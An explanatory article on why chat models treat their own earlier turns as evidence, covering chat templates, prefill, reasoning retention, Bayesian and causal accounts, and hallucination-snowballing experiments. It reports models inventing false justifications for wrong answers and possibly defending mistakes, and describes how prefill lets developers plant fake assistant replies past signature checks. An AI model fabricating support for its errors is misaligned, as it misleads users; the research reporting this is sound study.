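# Why language models treat earlier conversation turns as given and continue from them

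## How a chat model reads a conversation and writes the next turn

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, is a language model that answers messages in ordinary prose. It writes each reply by predicting what text should follow the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so early answers tend to shape later ones. When the first answer contains a mistake, the model often builds on it, or gives reasons for it if the user asks. This sometimes happens even when the same model gets the point right in a new conversation.

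### Tokens and the probability of a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, plus a few special markers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every entry in the list, the probability that this entry comes next. The chain rule of probability connects that narrow task to whole texts:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

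The left side is the probability of the complete text. The first factor on the right is the probability that a text begins with x₁. The upright bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability of x₂ given x₁, and the last is the probability of the final token given everything before it. Suppose a model assigns 0.05 to a text opening with "The", 0.01 to "cat" after "The", and 0.1 to "sat" after "The cat". The probability that a text begins with "The cat sat" is then 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The rule is exact, so a model that gets every factor right also gets the probability of every possible text right. Conditioning means using the text already present, which is written to the right of the bar, as evidence about what follows.

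The model writes its turn one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, samples one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers have long been able to adjust the sampling. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, the company's recent models have a default top-p of 0.99 and reject other values. This excludes only the least likely tokens, which together hold about 1% of the probability, so the model will still occasionally choose a token to which it gave a low probability.

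### A conversation as one string

A chat window shows separate messages from two parties, but the model receives a single string. A chat template is the rule for turning the messages into that string. In DeepSeek's example for its V4 models, the string opens with a marker for the beginning of the text, followed directly by the developer's instruction to be a helpful assistant. A marker then opens the user's turn, which contains the question "What is 2+2?", and another marker opens the assistant's turn. If the model is to reason before it answers, one more marker opens the reasoning. The model writes everything after that point.

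In a longer chat, a user might ask for the capital of Australia, get a wrong answer from the model, and question it. With the markers put into words, the string is then: *start of text, user's turn opens,* What is the capital of Australia? *assistant's turn opens,* Sydney. *assistant's turn ends, user's turn opens,* Are you sure? *assistant's turn opens.* If u₁ and u₂ are the two user messages and a₁ and a₂ are the two replies, the model produces a₂ according to p(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂). The model's first reply, a₁, is to the right of the bar with the user's messages, which means the prediction takes all three as given.

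At the start of the first reply, the model might have given "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" only 0.06 (the numbers are invented), and the random draw might still have picked "Sydney". The string keeps no record of those probabilities, so it looks the same as if "Sydney" had been nearly certain. Ordinary generation also never removes a token. An application can delete a reply and request a new one, as a "regenerate" button does, but within a conversation the model can correct a word only by writing more words after it.

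### What carries over from one turn to the next

OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* tells developers to join up the whole history and send it with every request. A chat application's apparent memory is mostly this transcript, which the application resends each time with one more exchange at the end. OpenAI can also store a conversation on its own servers, so that the developer sends only an identifier and the new message, but the model still has to process the earlier text, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input.

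The context is all the text the model has when it predicts the next token: instructions, user turns, its own earlier turns, and the results of any tools it has used, such as a web search. The assistant history is the model's own earlier replies as they appear in the context. Context length is limited, so in very long conversations the application may replace the oldest turns, including the model's replies, with a summary.

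A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current chat models, doesn't have to reprocess the whole transcript each time it is resent. It passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. In a step called attention, a position takes in information from other positions. Chat models use causal attention, in which a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The activations over "Sydney" therefore depend on the question and the markers before it, and they are the same whether the text stops there or continues for another thousand tokens. A server can recompute the activations at each turn or store and reuse them, and the results are identical apart from small rounding differences. Providers sell this storage and reuse as prompt caching. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* notes, writing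 to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input rate, and reading from it is discounted.

Later positions can therefore draw on some of the intermediate results behind the first answer, so the common claim that a chatbot remembers only its own words is too strong. They can't draw on all of these results, because at each layer a position uses only the earlier positions' inputs to that layer. The output of the top layer, which gave "Canberra" its probability of 0.9, feeds into no later position, and only the sampled token passes on directly from there. Lower layers may hold much of the same information, so the loss need not be large. Only experiments can show whether a model uses these intermediate results when a user asks about an earlier answer.

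Causal attention also means that when the user objects, the model can reassess "Sydney" only at the positions of the objection and those after it. The objection doesn't change what the model already computed at "Sydney" itself.

Reasoning models add a complication. Such a model writes out its working, often hidden from the user, before it answers, and the working can contain doubts and rejected alternatives that never make it into the reply. Whether the next turn's context includes this working depends on the provider and the model, and during 2026 the practice of the largest American companies moved towards keeping it:

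- Anthropic by default keeps the reasoning from all earlier turns on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. On older models its servers strip out the reasoning once the user sends a new message.
- OpenAI leaves out earlier turns' reasoning by default for models from before GPT-5.6 and includes it for GPT-5.6, though only models of the same family can reuse it. OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists persisted reasoning among the features of GPT-6 as well. For gpt-oss, the company's openly downloadable model, the advice in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* is to drop the reasoning once the model has given a final answer.
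- Under DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, earlier reasoning stays out of the context unless the model called a tool. In the Chinese version of DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* the condition is slightly different, and what counts is whether the request offers the model any tools.
- Google sends developers an encrypted form of the reasoning and asks them, in Google's *Thought Signatures*, to return it unchanged with the history. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* makes the return a condition for the model to keep its full context across turns.

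These are the companies' descriptions of their own products, and defaults change from one release to the next. Removing the earlier reasoning leaves the first reply directly after the question, as though the model had answered without thinking. It also changes the activations over the reply, because the preceding text is different. Anthropic notes that dropping a block of reasoning alters the cached text from that point onward. A result from a model that had lost its earlier reasoning may therefore not hold for a model that still has it.

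### Prefill: assistant text from another source

The assistant's turn is the part of the string between two markers, and whoever assembles the string can put words there. Prefill is text that someone other than the model has put in that turn. A developer may write the first few words of a reply and leave off the marker that would end the turn, and the model then continues from those words. OCaml's *package deepseek*, a library for DeepSeek's format, has an option that leaves the turn open. A developer may also insert an entire earlier reply, which takes no special access because the developer already supplies the history with each request. Developers have used prefill to force an answer into a certain format. It also gives researchers a convenient way to plant an error in the assistant history and watch what the model does next.

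The format doesn't distinguish supplied text from the model's own. The same marker opens the turn in both cases, and tokens carry no label of origin. Suppose the model in the Australian example had answered "Canberra", and a developer changed this to "Sydney" before sending the next request without the original reasoning. The resulting string would match the earlier one token for token, so the probabilities for the second reply would be the same. Text that the model generated itself (on-policy text) may still differ in style from text that came from another source (off-policy text). *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that some models can report the difference.

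Providers have begun to restrict these practices. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards refuse a request that ends in a partly written assistant turn, but developers can still invent replies earlier in the conversation. A newer measure, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, makes such edits harder to combine with hidden reasoning. Each block of reasoning carries a signature that ties it to everything before it, so a change to any earlier message invalidates the blocks that follow. The server then rejects the request or, if the developer has chosen this option, removes the affected blocks and continues. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, the measure is meant to stop outsiders from extracting Claude's reasoning to train rival models. It applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts from 31 August 2026 or later on four other models.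 The visible reply is unsigned, so a developer who removes all the reasoning blocks can still send back a reply that Claude never wrote.

### Where the probabilities come from

A model's probabilities come from two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to each token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so the penalty for "sat" is about 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 and would be about 0.1 at 0.9. This applies to every token, whether it belongs to a question or an answer, a textbook or a forum argument. The result is a base model, which can continue any kind of document and will write the user's side of a conversation as readily as the assistant's. G. and Lindsey point out that the model's output has no effect on what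 it reads next at this stage, because the text is fixed in advance and written by other people.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example replies, human preferences or rewards for success at tasks. As G. and Lindsey note, it typically trains only the assistant's outputs. The model reads the user's words as context but is not trained to predict them. Earlier assistant turns are also context when the model is being trained on a later one. Post-training therefore teaches the model to produce a good reply from a given history, and how it learns to handle a mistake in that history depends on which replies the developers reward. They could reward a frank retraction, or unintentionally reward a reply that merely sounds consistent.

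A model can adapt to its context without further training, an ability called in-context learning. If the context contains three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, the model will usually supply the French for it without being told to translate. Pretraining encourages this because in most documents the topic and the author's spelling, competence and opinions stay the same, so the earlier part is an excellent guide to the later part. The model also follows patterns that nobody intended. If the assistant's earlier turns contain three wrong sums, the model may continue the pattern with a fourth.

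Conversation would hardly be possible if models did not continue from earlier turns. A user who writes "make it shorter" relies on the model to treat its last reply as the thing to shorten, and a user halfway through a long calculation does not want the model to reconsider the first half at every turn. The format also allows a model to retract what it has written. The Australian string can properly continue with either "No, the capital is Canberra" or "Yes, it is Sydney", and only the learned probabilities favour one over the other. Continuing from earlier text becomes a fault when an earlier reply makes a false statement more likely than it would have been without that reply, or makes a retraction less likely even though the model could have given the right answer.

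## Theory: why a predictor takes its own words as evidence

One false statement can make later ones more likely even if the model predicts text perfectly. The model has no direct information about who wrote a text or why, so it has to estimate both from the words so far, which in a conversation include its own.

### Prediction as inference about a hidden author

An author's competence and opinions usually stay the same throughout a document, so a model that infers them early will predict the rest better. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) surveys earlier findings and argues that language models do this. They can infer and represent likely properties of the agent who produced a context, such as beliefs and goals, and these representations influence what the models write.

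Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put a similar idea into a formula. Let θ stand for whatever is hidden, which could be the author, the task or the situation. Then

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | θ, context) · p(θ | context)

where the sum runs over all the possibilities for θ. The prediction is an average of the predictions for each possibility, and possibilities that fit the context get more weight. Bayes' rule supplies the weights: p(θ | context) is proportional to the probability of θ before any text, times the probability of this text given θ. In-context learning is then inference about θ. In Xie and colleagues' example, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", which suggest a list of nationalities.

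The network needn't compute this sum explicitly, as long as it ends up with the same probabilities. Xie and colleagues proved that such inference can arise from plain next-token prediction. But their proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly, and their experiments used small networks and artificial text, so a commercial chat model might do something cruder.

A small example shows how much a single mistake can count. Suppose the assistant's turns in some body of text come from two sorts of author. A careful author makes an error in 2% of turns, and a careless one in 40%. Nine in ten conversations have a careful author, and the author stays the same throughout. The predicted error rate for the first turn is

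0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058

or 5.8%. Now suppose the first turn does contain an error. Careless authors account for 0.040 of the 0.058, so the probability that this author is careless rises from 10% to 0.040 / 0.058, or about 69%. The predicted error rate for the second turn is then 0.31 × 0.02 + 0.69 × 0.40, or about 28%. After a second error the author is almost certainly careless, and the predicted rate of about 39% is close to the ceiling of 40%.

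| Turns so far | Probability that the author is careless | Predicted error rate for the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.8% |
| One error | 69% | 28% |
| Two errors | 98% | 39% |
| One correct turn | 6% | 4.4% |
| One error, then six correct turns | 10% | 6.0% |

The last two rows show that an error is stronger evidence about the author than a correct turn is. An error is 20 times as likely from the careless author as from the careful one, while a correct turn is only about 1.6 times as likely from the careful author. It therefore takes about six correct turns to offset one error.

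These predictions are right if a single author of one of these two kinds wrote the text. They don't imply that errors become more frequent on average as a conversation goes on. If the model writes every turn itself and samples from these probabilities, the error rate at the second turn, averaged over all conversations, is 0.058 × 0.282 + 0.942 × 0.044, which is 5.8% again. But the errors are concentrated in a few conversations that go badly from start to finish, while most go well. Inference about a hidden author can therefore explain why a bad conversation stays bad, but a rise in the average error rate needs some further cause. If an experimenter plants an error in the first turn of every conversation, the model has a 28% chance of making an error in the second turn each time, whereas in ordinary use only 5.8% of these conversations would begin with an error.

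Chat models do update on their context in roughly this way in at least some settings. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant's answers expressed an unusual set of attitudes. As the number of exchanges grew, the probability that the next answer would match rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. A formula based on Bayesian updating predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with a correlation of 0.98 on data not used to fit it. Unlike the two-author example, the formula lets each further exchange count for less as the evidence accumulates. The experimenters supplied the assistant's answers, so the result doesn't show how a model responds to words it wrote itself.

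*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a language model settles on the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. In the two-author example, such a model's error rate would start at 2% and jump to 40% after one error.

### Observing a choice and making one

The calculation so far attributes an error to a careless author. When the model itself wrote the turn, the error may instead have come from an unlucky random draw.

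Statisticians distinguish between observing that something is the case and making it so. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Finding the sprinkler running is evidence about the season, and so about how much rain has fallen on the pavement, whereas turning it on yourself wets the pavement just the same but tells you nothing about the season. Statisticians write the probability that the pavement is slippery as p(slippery | sprinkler on) in the first case and p(slippery | do(sprinkler on)) in the second. The "do" marks an intervention, which cuts the link between the sprinkler and whatever normally controls it.

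*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies this to models that generate sequences. A model's outputs are actions, and it can learn about the world only from their effects. If it conditions on its own outputs as though someone else had produced them, it draws false conclusions, which the paper calls self-delusions.

In the simplest example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The model predicts the expert's results well. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty.

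Then the model takes the expert's place and draws a box at random from its own 50–50 prediction. Suppose it draws box 1. In the records, the expert always opened the box with the prize, so after conditioning on the choice, the model assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had drawn that one. The correct probability is still 1/2, because the draw did not depend on where the prize was.

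Let θ be the location, a the choice and o what the box turns out to contain. The two ways of updating are

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · p(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a)

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) · p(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total over all values of θ gives the probabilities. The lines differ only in the factor p(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. It belongs in the first line, because the expert's choice depended on θ. It drops out of the second because the model's choice did not. If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second line correctly puts the prize in box 2. The first line gives zero for both boxes, since no expert would have produced this sequence, and the model is left without a usable prediction.

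Ortega and colleagues' other main example is a slot machine with five arms, in which the delusion can persist despite evidence against it. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates the expert picks arm 3 and conditions on that choice. The odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, rise by a factor of 0.6 / 0.1, which is 6. If the arm then fails to pay, the odds fall by a factor of 0.75 / 0.25, which is 3. The odds are then twice as high as they were before the model tried the arm. If the model had treated its choice as an action, the same failure would have cut the odds to a third. Each model played three games of twenty rounds. The conditioning model settled mostly on a wrong arm in two games, while the model that treated its choices as actions ended on the best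 arm in all three.

A user's objection can have the same role as the arm's failure to pay. It is evidence against the model's earlier answer, but the model also treats having given that answer as evidence that it is correct, and may give this more weight than the objection.

In the two-author example, the factor p(a | θ) is 40% for the careless author and 2% for the careful one. If an error came only from the model's sampling noise, this factor should drop out of the calculation. The probability of a careless author then stays at 10%, and the predicted error rate stays at 5.8%, however many such errors the context contains.

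The problem arises only if there is a hidden confounder, something the model cannot see that influenced both the original authors' words and what came after them. In the game with the boxes, the confounder is the location of the prize. If the model had known the location, it would have made the same predictions whether it conditioned on the choice or treated it as an action. Ortega and colleagues expect little difference when the rest of the context already reveals most of the hidden information. By this reasoning, a model that answers from a document in its context is at less risk than one that has to guess from memory.

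The direction of causation also matters. If a model writing a story names the heroine Ada, that becomes her name, and the model should take it as given from then on. Ortega and colleagues note that when the choice comes first and determines θ, ordinary conditioning gives the right answer. Much of what a chat model writes is like this, such as the name of a variable in a program or the plan of an essay. Factual claims are different, because writing that Sydney is the capital of Australia does not make it true.

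A model's own answer can sometimes be useful evidence. The argument assumes that later predictions can use everything the earlier choice was based on. That assumption fails if a reasoning model worked on a problem for several minutes and the application then removed the working. The answer is then the main trace of that work in the visible text, and the model could reasonably give it some weight. An error can also be a sign that the model is weak on the topic, in which case more errors are likely. The 5.8% figure applies only to pure sampling noise.

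### Guesses that turn into evidence

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, extend the argument to language models with a hypothetical case. Someone asks a model about a research paper, and the model, unsure who wrote it, guesses "Maxwell". The context then contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. In the training data, such a statement is good evidence, because people who name a paper's author have usually looked at the paper. The model may therefore infer that Maxwell is the author and add more false claims that fit. Douglas and colleagues point out that a better predictor of the same data would do this too, so a larger model or more text of the same kind would not solve the problem.

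Ortega and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs a live expert. The model makes its own choice and the exchange continues from there, while the expert, who knows the hidden facts, shows what the right choice would have been. Training then raises the probability of the expert's choice. Recorded text can't provide these corrections, because it continues from what its author wrote, not from what the model would have written.

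Douglas and colleagues argue that the expert isn't necessary if the model trains on its own output. In the model's own games or conversations, some guesses are wrong and what follows reflects the error, so the model can learn that its own guesses are weaker evidence than an expert's statements. They tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. The training games came from experts who always knew the code. Part of the code was the same in every game, and the settings of the last five switches changed at random. A small transformer trained on these games could learn the fixed part but had to guess the rest. It still predicted that the lock would open, because the lock had always opened for the experts.

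The researchers then trained the model further on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. Their measure of delusion, which compares the model's predicted chance of success with the true one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model had become less confident in its guesses, but its accuracy in finding the code barely changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%. Douglas and colleagues leave the extension to full-scale language models to future work, so the padlock experiment shows only that the mechanism and its remedy are possible.

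### Exposure bias and recovery

Self-delusion would affect even a perfect predictor. Real models are imperfect, and an older explanation is that pretraining gives them no practice at continuing from their own output. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) observes that an early mistake can take a model into situations it never met in training, where it is likely to make more mistakes. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

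The corpus also contains errors, but writers usually remove their mistakes before publishing and seldom leave one in and retract it in the next sentence. Training therefore probably gives a base model less practice with open retractions than it needs for conversation.

As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues mixed the model's own tokens into training. At each step, the model received either the true previous token or one it had generated itself, chosen at random, and the share of its own tokens grew over time. On image captions, BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions, rose from 28.8 to 30.6. Using random tokens instead of the model's own also raised the score, to 29.2, so some of the benefit may come from practice with faulty text of any kind. Training only on the model's own tokens lowered the score to 11.2.

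Ranzato and colleagues saw a flaw in this sort of training. Suppose the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The next word in the reference is "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" twice. Ranzato and colleagues instead started with a model trained in the ordinary way, had it complete the sequence, and rewarded it for the quality of the whole. Post-training with rewards now works on a similar principle.

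Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a transformer continue either real Wikipedia text or text it had generated. Continuations of real text scored only about 1% better, and the gap did not grow as the earlier text went from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters also found a difference of about 1% in quality, and about 3% in how well the continuation fitted the earlier text. When the researchers shuffled the words of the earlier text, the model's output got worse but improved as it went on, which they call self-recovery.

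Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the different conclusion that errors do accumulate in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Let ε be the average error per token when the model continues genuine text, and T the number of tokens. If no mistake leads to another, the total error is T·ε. In the worst case, where mistakes keep compounding, it can reach T²·ε. They measured error as how far the predictions of an unadapted GPT-2 model departed from those of one adapted to Wikipedia. Over texts of up to 512 tokens, the total error grew almost with the square of the length. Ordinary sampling produced 39% more error than there would have been without accumulation, and always choosing the most likely token produced over 60% more.

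The difference in length may explain part of the disagreement, but the two groups also measured different things. He and colleagues call their measures proxies. Both groups used models far weaker than current ones and studied how closely a text resembled Wikipedia. A model could recover its grammar and style after a garbled passage and still repeat a false claim from the previous sentence, so self-recovery in this sense is weak evidence of whether a chat model will withdraw a mistake.

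He and colleagues also point out that ordinary training already makes the text a model generates more like the text in the corpus. The mismatch between the two gets smaller as models become better predictors, so exposure bias should shrink, whereas self-delusion should remain.

### Models as simulators of characters

If a model's predictions depend on who seems to be writing, its output will resemble that writer's. Janus, a pseudonymous author, popularised this description in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which separates the model from the characters it produces. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds took a similar view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). In Douglas and colleagues' summary of this view, a language model simulates a weighted combination of all the agents consistent with the context so far, rather than a single agent.

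Each turn then makes some characters less likely, and those that remain shape the next turn. After "Sydney", the candidates include a person who believes that Sydney is the capital, an expert who made a slip, and a comic character who is always wrong. If the user asks "Are you sure?", the expert would apologise and say Canberra, while the other two would insist. The simulator view thus implies that a model will stay in character, which may mean defending a mistake or correcting it. A model should withdraw a wrong answer more readily when the rest of the conversation reads like a careful expert's than when it reads like a boaster's. A developer's instruction to be careful helps by making careful characters more likely at the outset, but in the two-author example a single error overturned odds of nine to one.

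The view also implies that conversations with the same opening can diverge. One sample may lead to a character who is sure that Australia's capital is Sydney and another to a character who is sure it is Canberra, and each transcript can be internally consistent.

Inference about the character can affect decisions about future turns too. Douglas and colleagues describe a three-round card game in which playing a diamond every round always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A model that has learned from random players and must now produce a winning game starts with a heart two times in three. It does so because random players who start with a diamond usually break the sequence later, even though the model itself would have continued correctly. By analogy, a model might avoid starting a long correction because the writers it learned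 from seldom completed one, but the card game doesn't show that this happens.

A simulator account can fit almost any reply after the fact because there are so many possible characters. It can be tested only if someone specifies beforehand which characters a given context should favour.

### Why post-training complicates the argument

These arguments are about models that predict text, but chat models have also gone through post-training. If developers reward replies for being correct, the model's probabilities come to reflect which replies led to reward rather than what some author would write next. The correct reply earns the highest reward even after an error, so this training doesn't encourage the model to keep imitating the careless writer who would have made it. Training with rewards also typically uses text that the model generated itself, as both Ranzato and colleagues and Douglas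 and colleagues recommend.

The chat format could also help. Ortega and colleagues observe that a language model would need to treat the same token differently depending on whether the model produced it or it came from outside. Since the chat template marks the assistant's turns, post-training could in principle teach a model to give them less weight as evidence, though the model would need other cues to recognise a prefill.

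How strongly a model treats its own words as evidence depends on its training. A model rewarded only on single questions gets no practice with conversations in which its own first answer was wrong. Rewards for sounding consistent could make a model more likely to defend its mistakes. Post-training also starts from the pretrained model, often with a penalty for moving too far from it, so some of the pretrained model's tendencies may remain. Theory can't determine the balance between these effects.

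It can't determine the size of the effect either. The jump from 5.8% to 28% depends on the invented error rates of 2% and 40%. If the careless author made errors in only 4% of turns, the probability would rise from 2.2% to 2.4% after one error, a change too small for a user to notice.

Researchers have found that a model's error rate rises when its context contains its own errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Each of the mechanisms above could contribute to it, but some of their implications differ. If exposure bias is the cause, unfamiliar text should raise the error rate even if everything in it is true. If the hidden-author account is right, a fluent and familiar error should raise it because of what the error suggests about the writer. If the cause is a reward for appearing consistent, the effect should appear only after post-training. Two errors in the same conversation may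 also have no influence on each other, because the topic is hard and the model would have made both in separate conversations.

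## Experiments within one answer: stating a conclusion first and defending it

Asking a model about its second error in a new conversation can show whether that error depends on the first. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. Both models often gave a wrong answer in the first word of a reply and then supported it with a false claim, which they could usually identify as false when asked about it separately. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing and were the first to demonstrate it in a controlled experiment.

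### False claims that the model can recognise

The experiment used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the right answer is always yes. The second asks whether any US senator represented a certain state and had attended a certain college, and the right answer is always no. Each question in the third set lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a series of flights connects two of them, and the right answer is again always no. To justify a wrong answer, a model has to invent something specific that the researchers can check, such as a factorisation or a flight.

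When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685, and 9677 is prime. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

Zhang and colleagues repeated this check for every wrong answer. On average across the three sets, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 identified 87%.

| Model and questions | Wrong answers | False claims recognised in a new session | Wrong answers when told to think step by step |
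|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT, senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 0% |
| ChatGPT, flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4, prime numbers | 74.8% | 92.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4, senators | 87.0% | 74.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4, flights | 88.4% | 94.3% | 4.2% |

ChatGPT's 68.6% for senators is probably an error, because the count printed beside it, 98 out of 153, is 64%. Correcting it would lower ChatGPT's average only to about 66%.

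All the questions in a set have the same right answer, so a model that leans towards "yes" or "no" will look much better or worse than it is. With the prime numbers, this leaning could also distort the separate check. A model that said "no" to everything would get all 500 questions wrong and then pass every check, since none of the factors it proposed would divide the number. Such a leaning can't explain the flight results, because there the model had to say "yes" to make the mistake and "no" to recognise it.

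Recognising a false claim is also easier than avoiding one. To check a single flight, the model only has to look for it in the list. The results show that the models had the information they needed to reject their claims, but Zhang and colleagues never replaced the wrong first word with the right one to see whether the false claim would disappear. The closest they came to testing the cause was having the model work through the problem before answering.

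### Why an early answer is often a guess

GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" in 95.7% of its replies, and ChatGPT in 98.4%. People often answer in this order too, but they can think before they speak. A model with no hidden reasoning has to produce that first word using only the computation that fits in a fixed number of layers. Showing by trial division that 9677 is prime takes 25 divisions, one for each prime up to 97. A model that writes out its working can do them one at a time, building on the steps it has already written.

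Zhang and colleagues support this with a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal. In a single step, a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems that split into many parts that can be solved in parallel. Finding a route through a network of flights is not such a problem, unless some widely held conjectures are false. But the result applies only above a certain level of difficulty, so it doesn't prove that 14 cities are too many.

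The false explanation then follows much as in the hypothetical case of the paper by "Maxwell". People who write that a number isn't prime have usually found a factor, so a factorisation is a likely continuation of "No", even though the model hasn't done the division. In the main experiment the models always chose the most likely token, so unlucky sampling did not cause the errors. Raising the temperature to 0.9 changed the average error rates by less than two percentage points.

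Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced GPT-4's wrong answers from 1,251 to 58 out of 1,500, and ChatGPT's from 902 to 141. The instruction both delays the answer and gives the model more computation, so the improvement doesn't show how many of the errors came from committing to an answer early. Snowballing still occurred within the step-by-step reasoning. In one solution, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three onward flights when it had two, then named a third that didn't exist. GPT-4 could recognise the false claim in 55 of its 58 remaining errors.

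Later studies mostly agree that the order of reasoning and conclusion matters. *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs* (2025) found that models tended to guess when told to answer school mathematics questions directly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a prompt that normally helped a model to reason stopped working when other instructions made the model state its conclusion first. But reasoning first can also do harm. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes three cases, too few to show how common this is, in which a model that interprets images was right when it answered first and wrong when it reasoned first. In one, the model saw the picture correctly but then reasoned its way to what would be typical of the cuisine instead of what was visible.

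The error rates of the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are a poor guide to current models. When a reasoning model opens with "No", it may have already worked out the answer, and the explanation that follows may be sound. Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. *HALoGEN* (2025), a broader test of false claims, reused the senator and flight questions and told models to begin their answers about senators with yes or no.

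A closer follow-up, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), examines long factual answers from three families of openly available models with their reasoning switched off. Claude checked each claim by searching the web. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose with size to 1.71 in the model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in bigger models.

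After a supported claim, the chance that the next claim would be unsupported was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the largest of these models. Multiplying by the ratios gives roughly 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model was therefore more accurate in both situations, but an unsupported claim raised its chance of making another by more.

Errors could also cluster because some parts of a subject are obscure. Chakrabarti tried to allow for this by looking only at answers that contained both kinds of claim. This excludes subjects the model knows nothing about, but one passage in an answer can still be harder than the rest. In another experiment, Chakrabarti adjusted the model's probabilities wherever they differed too much from a stronger model's, and the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. This is better evidence that earlier errors cause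 later ones, although some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

### Errors planted in the working

Planting an error deals with the problem of difficult passages, because the experimenter chooses where the error goes. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then inserted a mistake, such as moving a decimal point or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". Each of the seven continued from its altered text as though it had written all of it, and Llama 3.1 405B checked the result against the known answer.

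In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and she works 45 hours. The altered solution used an overtime rate of 1.5 times, which would lead to $475 instead of the correct $460. Llama 3.3 70B continued with the wrong rate at first, then pointed out that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the rate.

Most attempts ended less well. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the success rate of the three models with fewer than 30 billion parameters fell by an average of 78.1 percentage points. Silver and colleagues report an average fall of 41.7 points for the larger models other than DeepSeek's R1, but that figure matches their results for GSM-Symbolic, a variant of the same problems. Their GSM8K results give an average of 45.1 points. R1 fell only from 96.4% to 89.3% on GSM8K, though it lost about 18 points on GSM-Symbolic.

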